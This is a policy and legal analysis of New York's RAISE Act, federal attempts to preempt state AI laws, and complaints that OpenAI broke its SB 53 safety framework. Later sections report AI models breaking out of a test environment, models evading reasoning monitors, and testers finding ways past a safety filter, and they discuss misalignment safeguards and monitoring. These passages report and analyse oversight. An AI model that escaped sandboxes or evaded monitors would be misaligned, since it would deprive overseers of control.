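Large developers will also pay for the office by sharing the costs of administering the law. SB 53 charges no such fees. Dedicated funding makes it more likely that someone will read the reports, although DIGIT still has to recruit people who can understand them. The office's first annual report on AI safety, which may recommend changes to the law, is due in 2028.

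Two other bodies will support the office. On 17 November, James announced an enforcement unit that will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. She had chosen its leader, Cristy Phillips, but was still hiring staff. Hochul also launched a research center at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and state capital funding. Its researchers will study whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). The center will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, but the RAISE Act doesn't expressly give either the right to test a company's unreleased models.

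### The proposed RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October 2026, before the first RAISE Act had taken effect, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill, the RAISE Act 2.0 (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). It would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, including well-funded companies that have no public products yet. The bill would again judge companies by their spending, an approach Hochul had removed.

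The bill would require independent, state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, told StateScoop that examiners need as much technical knowledge as the companies' researchers, so that companies can't run "circles around them". Developers would also have to report within 72 hours if a model's risks or its ability to automate AI research rose significantly, which would restore some reporting before anyone is hurt.

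The proposal goes beyond the June 2025 bill by letting DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's deployment in New York. Snyder argued that the state may need such powers if AI systems speed up their own development so much that safety measures can't keep up. Hochul had removed the weaker controls in the first bill, but by September 2026 she was suggesting that the state could look into an AI "kill switch", which neither New York's law nor SB 53 requires.

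## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

California and New York can enforce their AI laws only as long as federal law does not override them. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and that December President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge such laws in court. As of early December 2026, none of these efforts had overridden SB 53, and the leading bills in Congress no longer included provisions to override stronger state laws.

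### How a state law can lose its force

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Even if a statute doesn't mention state law, courts can find preemption if a company could not obey both laws or if the state law would obstruct Congress's goals. A federal agency's regulations can also preempt state law, but only if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject.

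A court can also strike down a state law for violating the Constitution itself. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. A challenge on these grounds looks weak against SB 53, which treats California and out-of-state companies the same way. Such challenges became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected one against California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

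The federal government can also pressure a state by attaching conditions to grants. The state's law remains valid, but legislators have to decide whether keeping it is worth losing the money. A president can generally add such conditions only if Congress has allowed it.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can direct them to sue states, review state laws or draft a bill, but it can't repeal a state law. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* notes that Trump's order did not by itself displace any state AI requirements.

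### The moratorium and Trump's order

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This moratorium would probably have made SB 53 unenforceable until 2035. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, a week before Wiener added the transparency rules to SB 53.

By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). Congress had not adopted it when Trump issued his order on 11 December. He wanted one "minimally burdensome" national standard and argued that 50 different sets of state rules made compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial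 Intelligence* (2025) contains six main instructions:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy.
- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to deny some federal broadband money to states with laws on that list, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.
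- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
- Trump's advisers had to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws.

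SB 53 doesn't regulate what a model tells its users, so the FTC's statement should not affect it. The instructions to the Commerce Department and the FCC are more relevant. The Commerce list had to include laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. An FCC standard could overlap with California's reporting requirements, but the FCC would have to show that Congress gave it authority over AI models, and its main statute covers telephones, broadcasting and cable.

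Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. He did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk, although he left room for other exemptions. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026.

The Attorney General announced the task force on 9 January 2026, as Werner (2026) reported in *U.S. Justice Department Forms AI Litigation Task Force to Challenge State Laws*. The law firm Baker Botts predicted slow progress in *Inside the DOJ's new AI Litigation Task Force* because the Commerce Department would have to refer a law to the task force, the Justice Department would have to sue, and a judge would have to block the law. The order's text does not require the task force to wait for a referral, but the Justice Department still has to persuade a judge, and Trump cannot change that by executive order.

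The administration has also pressured state legislators without going to court. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, and the timing alone doesn't prove that it caused the bill to fail. Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

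### The lawsuits over other state laws

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 in court. The lawsuits so far concern a Colorado law on discrimination and a California law on training data, and they differ in how much they threaten SB 53.

Trump's order named only one state AI law, Colorado's, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) pointed out. The law bans "algorithmic discrimination", in which an AI system treats people unfairly on grounds such as race or sex. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit later that month. This seems to have been the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law*.

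The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it forces companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. SB 53 has no rules of this kind, so a victory on that ground would not affect it. xAI's own complaint claims that the Colorado law compels speech, burdens interstate commerce and is too vague, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A company could more easily adapt these arguments against SB 53.

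The case over training data is a bigger threat to SB 53. California's AB 2013 requires AI companies to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, takes the company's property and is unconstitutionally vague. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* calls this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law, but the ruling did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

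xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from a group that supports the law, expected an opinion before the end of 2026. Legal experts told Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that the court's reasoning could undermine disclosure laws across the country, and the article notes that this could happen even if the company loses. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, also treat California as an early test case.

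Courts generally tolerate laws that make a business disclose plain facts about its products, such as the ingredients in food. They are more suspicious of laws that make a business express an opinion. SB 53 requires developers to disclose plain facts, such as a model's release date, and also assessments that involve a good deal of judgment, such as whether the model could help kill more than 50 people. A developer could argue that California is forcing it to speak on a disputed subject.

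California could reply that SB 53 lets developers reach their own conclusions and that the state has a very strong interest in preventing mass deaths. It would also have a good answer to the property claim, because the law lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

xAI is one of the five companies known to be large frontier developers, so it could have sued over SB 53 as well. It may have had less reason to, since the law asks for documents that many developers already published and lets each company choose its own precautions. If the Ninth Circuit rules broadly for xAI, a lawsuit against SB 53 would become much more attractive.

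### What SB 53 provides about federal and local law

California's legislators anticipated some of these conflicts. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". Federal law would prevail even without this clause, but the words "to the extent" show that the rest of the Act should survive. A separate clause is meant to keep the remaining provisions in force if a court strikes one down. If Congress preempted only the rules on safety frameworks, for example, California could still protect whistleblowers.

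The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. If a Defense Department contract prohibited a developer from publishing something that SB 53 requires it to publish, the contract would prevail on that point, but the developer's other duties under the Act would remain.

The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document as an alternative to California's incident reporting rules if it is equivalent or stricter and is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the alternative must declare this to the office. If the federal standards later become too weak, the office must withdraw the designation.

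Suppose a federal agency issues voluntary guidance in which it asks developers to report incidents within 10 days, and the office designates that guidance. Birch, the invented company with $800 million in revenue, declares that it will follow it. If Birch reports an incident after 12 days, it has broken California law, even though the federal guidance was voluntary and California's deadline is 15 days. The arrangement spares Birch from following two sets of rules and lets California enforce federal guidance that nobody else can enforce.

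The disadvantage is that the federal document doesn't have to require any report to California. The state could then learn of an incident only if federal officials chose to share the report. Legislators could have avoided this by asking developers to send California a copy, which would have taken developers almost no extra work.

SB 53 itself bans local rules adopted since 1 January 2025, but only those specifically about frontier developers and catastrophic risk. San Francisco could still restrict how the city's police use chatbots, for example. California therefore accepted, for its own cities, the argument for uniform rules that Trump makes against the states. But California put a safety law in place when it stopped cities from writing their own, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have stopped the states without creating any federal safety rules for frontier models.

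### Whether SB 53 should be the national standard

When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Tran argued that it could also be a blueprint for a national law. The think tank CSIS noted in 2026 that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored the industry's own practices had become law. It thought the modest laws could guide a federal framework that would preempt state laws.

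The case for a single standard depends partly on how much state laws differ, and the differences on frontier safety were modest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill would all make major developers publish safety protocols. After SB 53 passed, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that closer agreement between California and New York would help states answer complaints about a "patchwork". New York then copied most of California's text. Trump's concern for start-ups also barely applies to frontier models, because they are so expensive to train.

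OpenAI's position has changed over time. In 2025, it asked California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks. If California had agreed, a developer that followed a suitable European code could have argued that it had no further obligations to the state.

By August 2026, OpenAI was promoting what it called "reverse federalism", in which states would adopt compatible protections while Congress argued, and those protections would eventually become the national standard. It had supported the New York and Illinois laws and was asking California to strengthen SB 53. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, as The Next Web reported.

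OpenAI's requests in both years would reduce the number of different rules it has to follow. In 2025 it wanted California to defer to rules made elsewhere, but in 2026 it wanted states to write the rules that Congress would later adopt. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, thought the new name was unnecessary: "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me." Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

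Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that SB 53 is a good first step for a state but argues it would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. The group objects that the law lacks verification and sets no minimum standard. Without such a standard, a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

The group also claims that SB 53 never requires a company to mitigate a known danger, which is true unless the company has promised to do so in its own framework. The group's preferred example of a better law was the RAISE Act, which it praised for banning unreasonably risky models, but Hochul's rewrite later removed that ban.

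Its other two objections apply only to a federal version. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can update SB 53 fairly easily, whereas Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree. A federal law would therefore need to let an agency change which models the law covers and which incidents companies must report. It would also need to give officials emergency powers to act if they discovered an imminent catastrophe.

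The objection about updating is especially persuasive if the federal law also preempts state laws. New York or Illinois can still pass a stronger law if another state's is weak, but a weak federal law with broad preemption would stop them, and it might remain in force long after the technology had made it outdated.

### The federal bills of 2026

The first major bipartisan proposal of the year combined safety rules with preemption of state AI laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democratic partner on the bill. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. They published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little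 about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

That month the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identified a timing problem in a separate federal blueprint from OpenAI. Congress could preempt state laws immediately, but the tests, measurements and certified assessors that the blueprint relied on did not exist yet and would take years to develop. If Congress preempted first, there could be a period with no working state or federal AI laws. Any bill that preempts state laws before its own safety rules are ready carries the same risk.

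Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It borrowed heavily from California's law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same limits of 50 people and $1 billion, and a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) gives the same threshold of 10^26 operations. But the bill would also have required annual independent audits of developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, explains that it would have preempted state law on three functions, rather than on all AI development as in the June draft. Under both versions, states could still have regulated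 how people deploy AI.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

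Two days after that report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They warned Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

By early December, the leading proposals had moved closer to the groups' position on state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

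| Proposal | Main safety rules | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | None for frontier models | No enforcement of most laws for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Requirements for frontier developers | Three-year preemption |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Transparency, incident reports and audits | Preemption of three specific functions |
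| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Would override them |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards; liability for models' unintended actions | Stronger laws survive |

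Hashim and colleagues called the retreat from preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". They also wrote that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach to releasing models. A year earlier, Trump had asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard.

None of the three proposals is law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. If Congress passes a federal floor, SB 53 would normally stay in force alongside it, and companies would have to meet the stricter rule on each point. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of its requirements would not take effect until 18 months later, in mid-2028.

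## Complaints that OpenAI broke its own safety framework

Congress has so far left SB 53 in force, but the law's effect also depends on whether California enforces it. In 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires the company to follow. In February it alleged that safeguards were missing for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and in September that risk assessments were missing for GPT-6 Astra and two earlier releases. OpenAI says it complied with the law. By early December, California Attorney General Rob Bonta did not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 over either complaint.

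### What developers published in 2026

The Future of Life Institute found that all five known large frontier developers had published frameworks by July 2026. But nobody appears to have published company-by-company figures on compliance with SB 53. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that to carry out the law, California still had to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be.

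Some reports on individual models are very detailed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of the company's safety filters and found six techniques that got past it on every sample request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. A much shorter summary would have met SB 53's requirements.

OpenAI's frameworks are less consistent. In some passages OpenAI names a safeguard and says when it applies, while in others it promises only "appropriate" measures. Both complaints depend on this wording.

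### How a promise becomes enforceable

The Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53, so it can only publish its allegations and hope that Bonta acts. To win, he would have to show that a document was the company's framework under SB 53, that it contained a definite commitment, and that the company broke that commitment. SB 53's defense for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to false statements, but it does not expressly excuse a company that misunderstood its own framework.

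Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules ..." This arrangement rewards vague commitments and can penalize ambitious ones. A company that promises five tests and runs four breaks the law, even though it runs more tests than a company that complies by promising three and running all three.

A company might still make demanding promises to reassure customers or regulators elsewhere. New York will also require more detail starting in January 2027. A company that finds a promise unworkable can openly amend its framework instead of breaking it.

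### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "high" cybersecurity rating

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity. In the system card, however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out and was treating the model as High as a precaution.

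The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company last updated before SB 53 became law. A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws.

OpenAI used three sets of tests to decide whether a model might be High: security puzzles, attacks on web applications with known weaknesses, and longer attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. It completed 80% of the attacks on simulated networks (12 of 15), compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

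The framework sets out the threshold, the associated risks and the safeguards in adjoining columns of a table. The entry for High cybersecurity reads, in outline:

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| Associated risks | More numerous and larger cyberattacks; also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls might stop the company from tracking and reducing other risks |
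| Safeguards | Strong security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment; contributions to cyberdefense |

Misuse means a person uses the model to do harm. Misalignment means the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for a serious cyberattack.

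OpenAI described extensive safeguards against misuse, including training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring users' conversations. But the Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against misalignment, which the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put in place before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

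OpenAI largely conceded this point in the system card. It was monitoring its staff's use of Codex models only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action in progress. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment, the document in which it justifies its protections. It argues in its defense that the framework did not require those safeguards for this model.

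### Two readings of the disputed wording

OpenAI says the framework requires safeguards against misalignment only if a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. In a note in the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said this was the intended meaning. It promised to make the condition more explicit in future versions.

The best argument for this reading rests on the purpose of the safeguards. The framework requires a High model to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce "the associated risk of severe harm". The cybersecurity entry describes only one risk of a model acting against OpenAI's controls, and that risk arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If a model cannot act alone for long, OpenAI can argue that the safeguards have no such risk to reduce. OpenAI also calls the safeguards "guidelines" in the heading above them,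 which sounds less strict than "rules".

On the Midas Project's reading, the High rating is enough. The safeguards column calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI wrote conditions into this column when it wanted them, limiting the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment.

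Another table in the framework supports the Midas Project's reading. It covers "research categories", which are capabilities that OpenAI was still learning to measure, including long-range autonomy. If a model has that ability and is High in any main category, the framework requires a misalignment safeguards report. A High cybersecurity model with long-range autonomy would therefore need such a report anyway, so on OpenAI's reading, the separate requirement in the cybersecurity entry would add very little.

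This argument isn't conclusive, because companies often repeat themselves in policy documents and OpenAI listed the response for long-range autonomy only as "potential". But at least one outside reader had understood the framework similarly before the dispute. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

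The Midas Project's reading fits the framework's wording better, while OpenAI's better fits the reasoning behind that wording. OpenAI weakened its case by publishing its explanation on the day it released the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, wrote, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," and objected that OpenAI could have either updated its plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed it.

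SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework. A judge could apply the contract law principle that unclear words are interpreted against the party that wrote them. If judges instead interpreted unclear words in companies' favor, companies would have another reason to write vaguely.

### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, its defense depends on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", which measure something related to it, and that internal experts had confirmed the result. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold.

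The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The model completed none of the multi-stage attacks that Irregular, an outside security company, asked it to carry out under realistic constraints. But OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through the company's own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

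An improvement in autonomy does not show that the model was autonomous enough to carry out a serious attack alone. But OpenAI assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy without having a reliable test for it. It treated cybersecurity differently, assuming the model had High capability because it could not rule that out.

High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy also overlap. A model can qualify as High by automating a cyberattack from beginning to end, and the framework gives a cyberattack without human direction as an example of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could answer that autonomy is the harder test, since it may require the model to deceive people when an attack depends on deception. Still, a company should be cautious about ruling out long-range autonomy if it cannot rule out High cybersecurity ability.

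Bonta would also have to prove that the internal deployment was "large-scale", because the disputed safeguard does not depend on public release. OpenAI described its monitoring of internal use as large-scale, which suggests that many employees used Codex models, but it gave no figures for this model. He would also have to prove that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding in February. Nolan treated it as binding, and the OpenAI reply she reported disputed the framework's meaning rather than its legal status.

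### The new framework of May 2026

In May, OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53 and also uses it to summarize its compliance with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework still describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

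| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risk categories | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
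| Model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | High: a list of required safeguards, including those against misalignment | Tier 2: no specific safeguards listed |
| Model that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems | Critical: halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: no specific safeguards listed |

The new framework is broader than the old one. It adds loss of control and harmful manipulation as main categories and uses California's much lower threshold for catastrophic harm. It also makes some precise commitments, such as encrypting unreleased model weights and publishing a justification for any material change within 30 days.

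Its promises about safeguards are weaker. OpenAI says it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. It says it "may" seek advice from outside experts. The document omits the promise to stop development of a Critical model and the disputed requirement for safeguards against misalignment.

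If the Preparedness Framework was binding in February, OpenAI's legal obligations became looser in May, although it did not withdraw the older document. A complaint like February's would give a developer good reason to separate its legal duties from its more ambitious policies, but the timing does not prove that this was OpenAI's motive. OpenAI also had to satisfy European rules, and one document for both governments was convenient.

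The older promises may still have some legal force through SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework and then ignored it, Bonta could argue that the statement was misleading. OpenAI could respond that it made the statement in good faith.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint was about the new framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by not publishing required risk assessments. The group cited the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had published no risk tiers for any of them.

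OpenAI again said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". On this view, OpenAI did not need to rate the models again under the newer framework.

The framework's wording partly supports OpenAI. In it, OpenAI says that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. OpenAI promises to document its assessment results in a model report and to publish "details" when a model launches. Forlini reported that OpenAI had promised a tier from one to three in all four categories, but the framework has no tier table for one of them, harmful manipulation, which OpenAI calls "exploratory".

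The missing tier makes little practical difference for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, whose definition of Critical closely matches Tier 3 in the new framework, so readers could work out the tier. The definitions for biological and chemical weapons also match closely, so a High rating there corresponds to Tier 2.

Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no overall rating for it. It covers parts of the problem, such as self-improvement, long-range autonomy and attempts to undermine safeguards, but of these only self-improvement has High and Critical thresholds. A reader therefore cannot convert OpenAI's published ratings into a loss-of-control tier.

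The public had good reason to want the missing information about Astra's tier, because two months before the model's release OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. With a Tier 3 model, even close monitoring cannot rule out that the model is evading human control.

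OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. In a separate post, OpenAI said it monitored all agentic uses of Astra (those in which the model carries out tasks itself) for risky behavior and misalignment, including during training. But the tiers mainly measure how capable a model is of escaping control, and that capability can increase even if the model behaves better than its predecessor.

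SB 53's rules on transparency reports strengthen the complaint. If OpenAI assessed catastrophic risk from loss of control under the new framework, it had to publish a summary of the results, whether or not it had promised one in the framework. If it didn't make that assessment, it may have broken the framework, in which it says it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks.

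OpenAI could argue that a formal assessment of loss of control was not yet "appropriate and practicable", since the company described most of these tiers as exploratory. It could also argue that the tests of misaligned behavior were the assessment and that it summarized them adequately. The second argument is more promising, because SB 53 requires a summary of results but does not prescribe a format. Its weakness is that, according to Forlini, the system cards had no section for any of the new framework's four categories.

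The September complaint is therefore strong on loss of control and weak on the other categories. It also depends less on one disputed phrase than the February complaint did. Bonta could ask OpenAI for its internal assessments and compare them with what the company published.

### What the attorney general has done

Bonta had begun preparing for such cases before SB 53 took effect. He announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). His office would need that expertise to question OpenAI's judgment about a model's autonomy.

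After the February complaint, Bonta's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Bonta does not appear to have commented publicly on the merits of either complaint. On 30 September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). His office also said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law in general (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Neither statement shows that he had opened a case under SB 53.

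Bonta did sue OpenAI on 16 November, over the July intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the Midas Project's argument. But the penalties he requests are for violating the Unfair Competition Law, at $2,500 per violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

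The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, so Bonta could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under it. The law also allows him to seek remedies that SB 53's penalty section does not mention, such as a court order to stop the conduct and the surrender of profits. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order could be a much greater burden than a fine.

He may also have avoided SB 53 because OpenAI's new framework would be hard to enforce against experimental models. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Its promise that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes, isolated test environments, with restricted outside connections "by default" might therefore not cover an experimental model that escaped.

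Private groups have also used the same law. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking a court order in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

Bonta has not sued OpenAI under SB 53 so far, but that does not establish that OpenAI complied with the law. An investigation could be under way in secret, and no court has ruled on either complaint. Companies still don't know how strictly California will interpret their frameworks, almost a year after the law took effect.

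### How large a fine could be

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation but does not explain how to count violations. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the simplest count is one, for a maximum of $1 million, because OpenAI allegedly failed to apply one set of safeguards to one model. If Bonta also proved that OpenAI's claim of compliance was false or misleading, and that the company had no good-faith defense, he could seek another $1 million.

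Nolan wrote that the penalty could depend on how long a violation lasted. If each day counted as a separate violation, 30 days without the safeguards would expose OpenAI to $30 million in penalties. That reading seems unlikely, because SB 53's penalty section refers to the severity of a violation and does not set a daily fine. New York's RAISE Act explicitly sets a daily fine for companies that fail to register.

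The September complaint allows more ways of counting:

| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| One continuing failure to publish assessments | 1 | $1 million |
| One for each release | 3 | $3 million |
| Two for each release: breaking the framework and publishing an incomplete report | 6 | $6 million |
| One for each release in each category that has a tier table | 9 | $9 million |
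| One for each release in all four categories | 12 | $12 million |

Counting by release fits the Act best, because SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model. If the full version of GPT-5.6 did not differ substantially from the preview, OpenAI could argue that the two releases required only one report, which would reduce the maximum to $2 million. The two larger totals are harder to justify because one report can cover every category.

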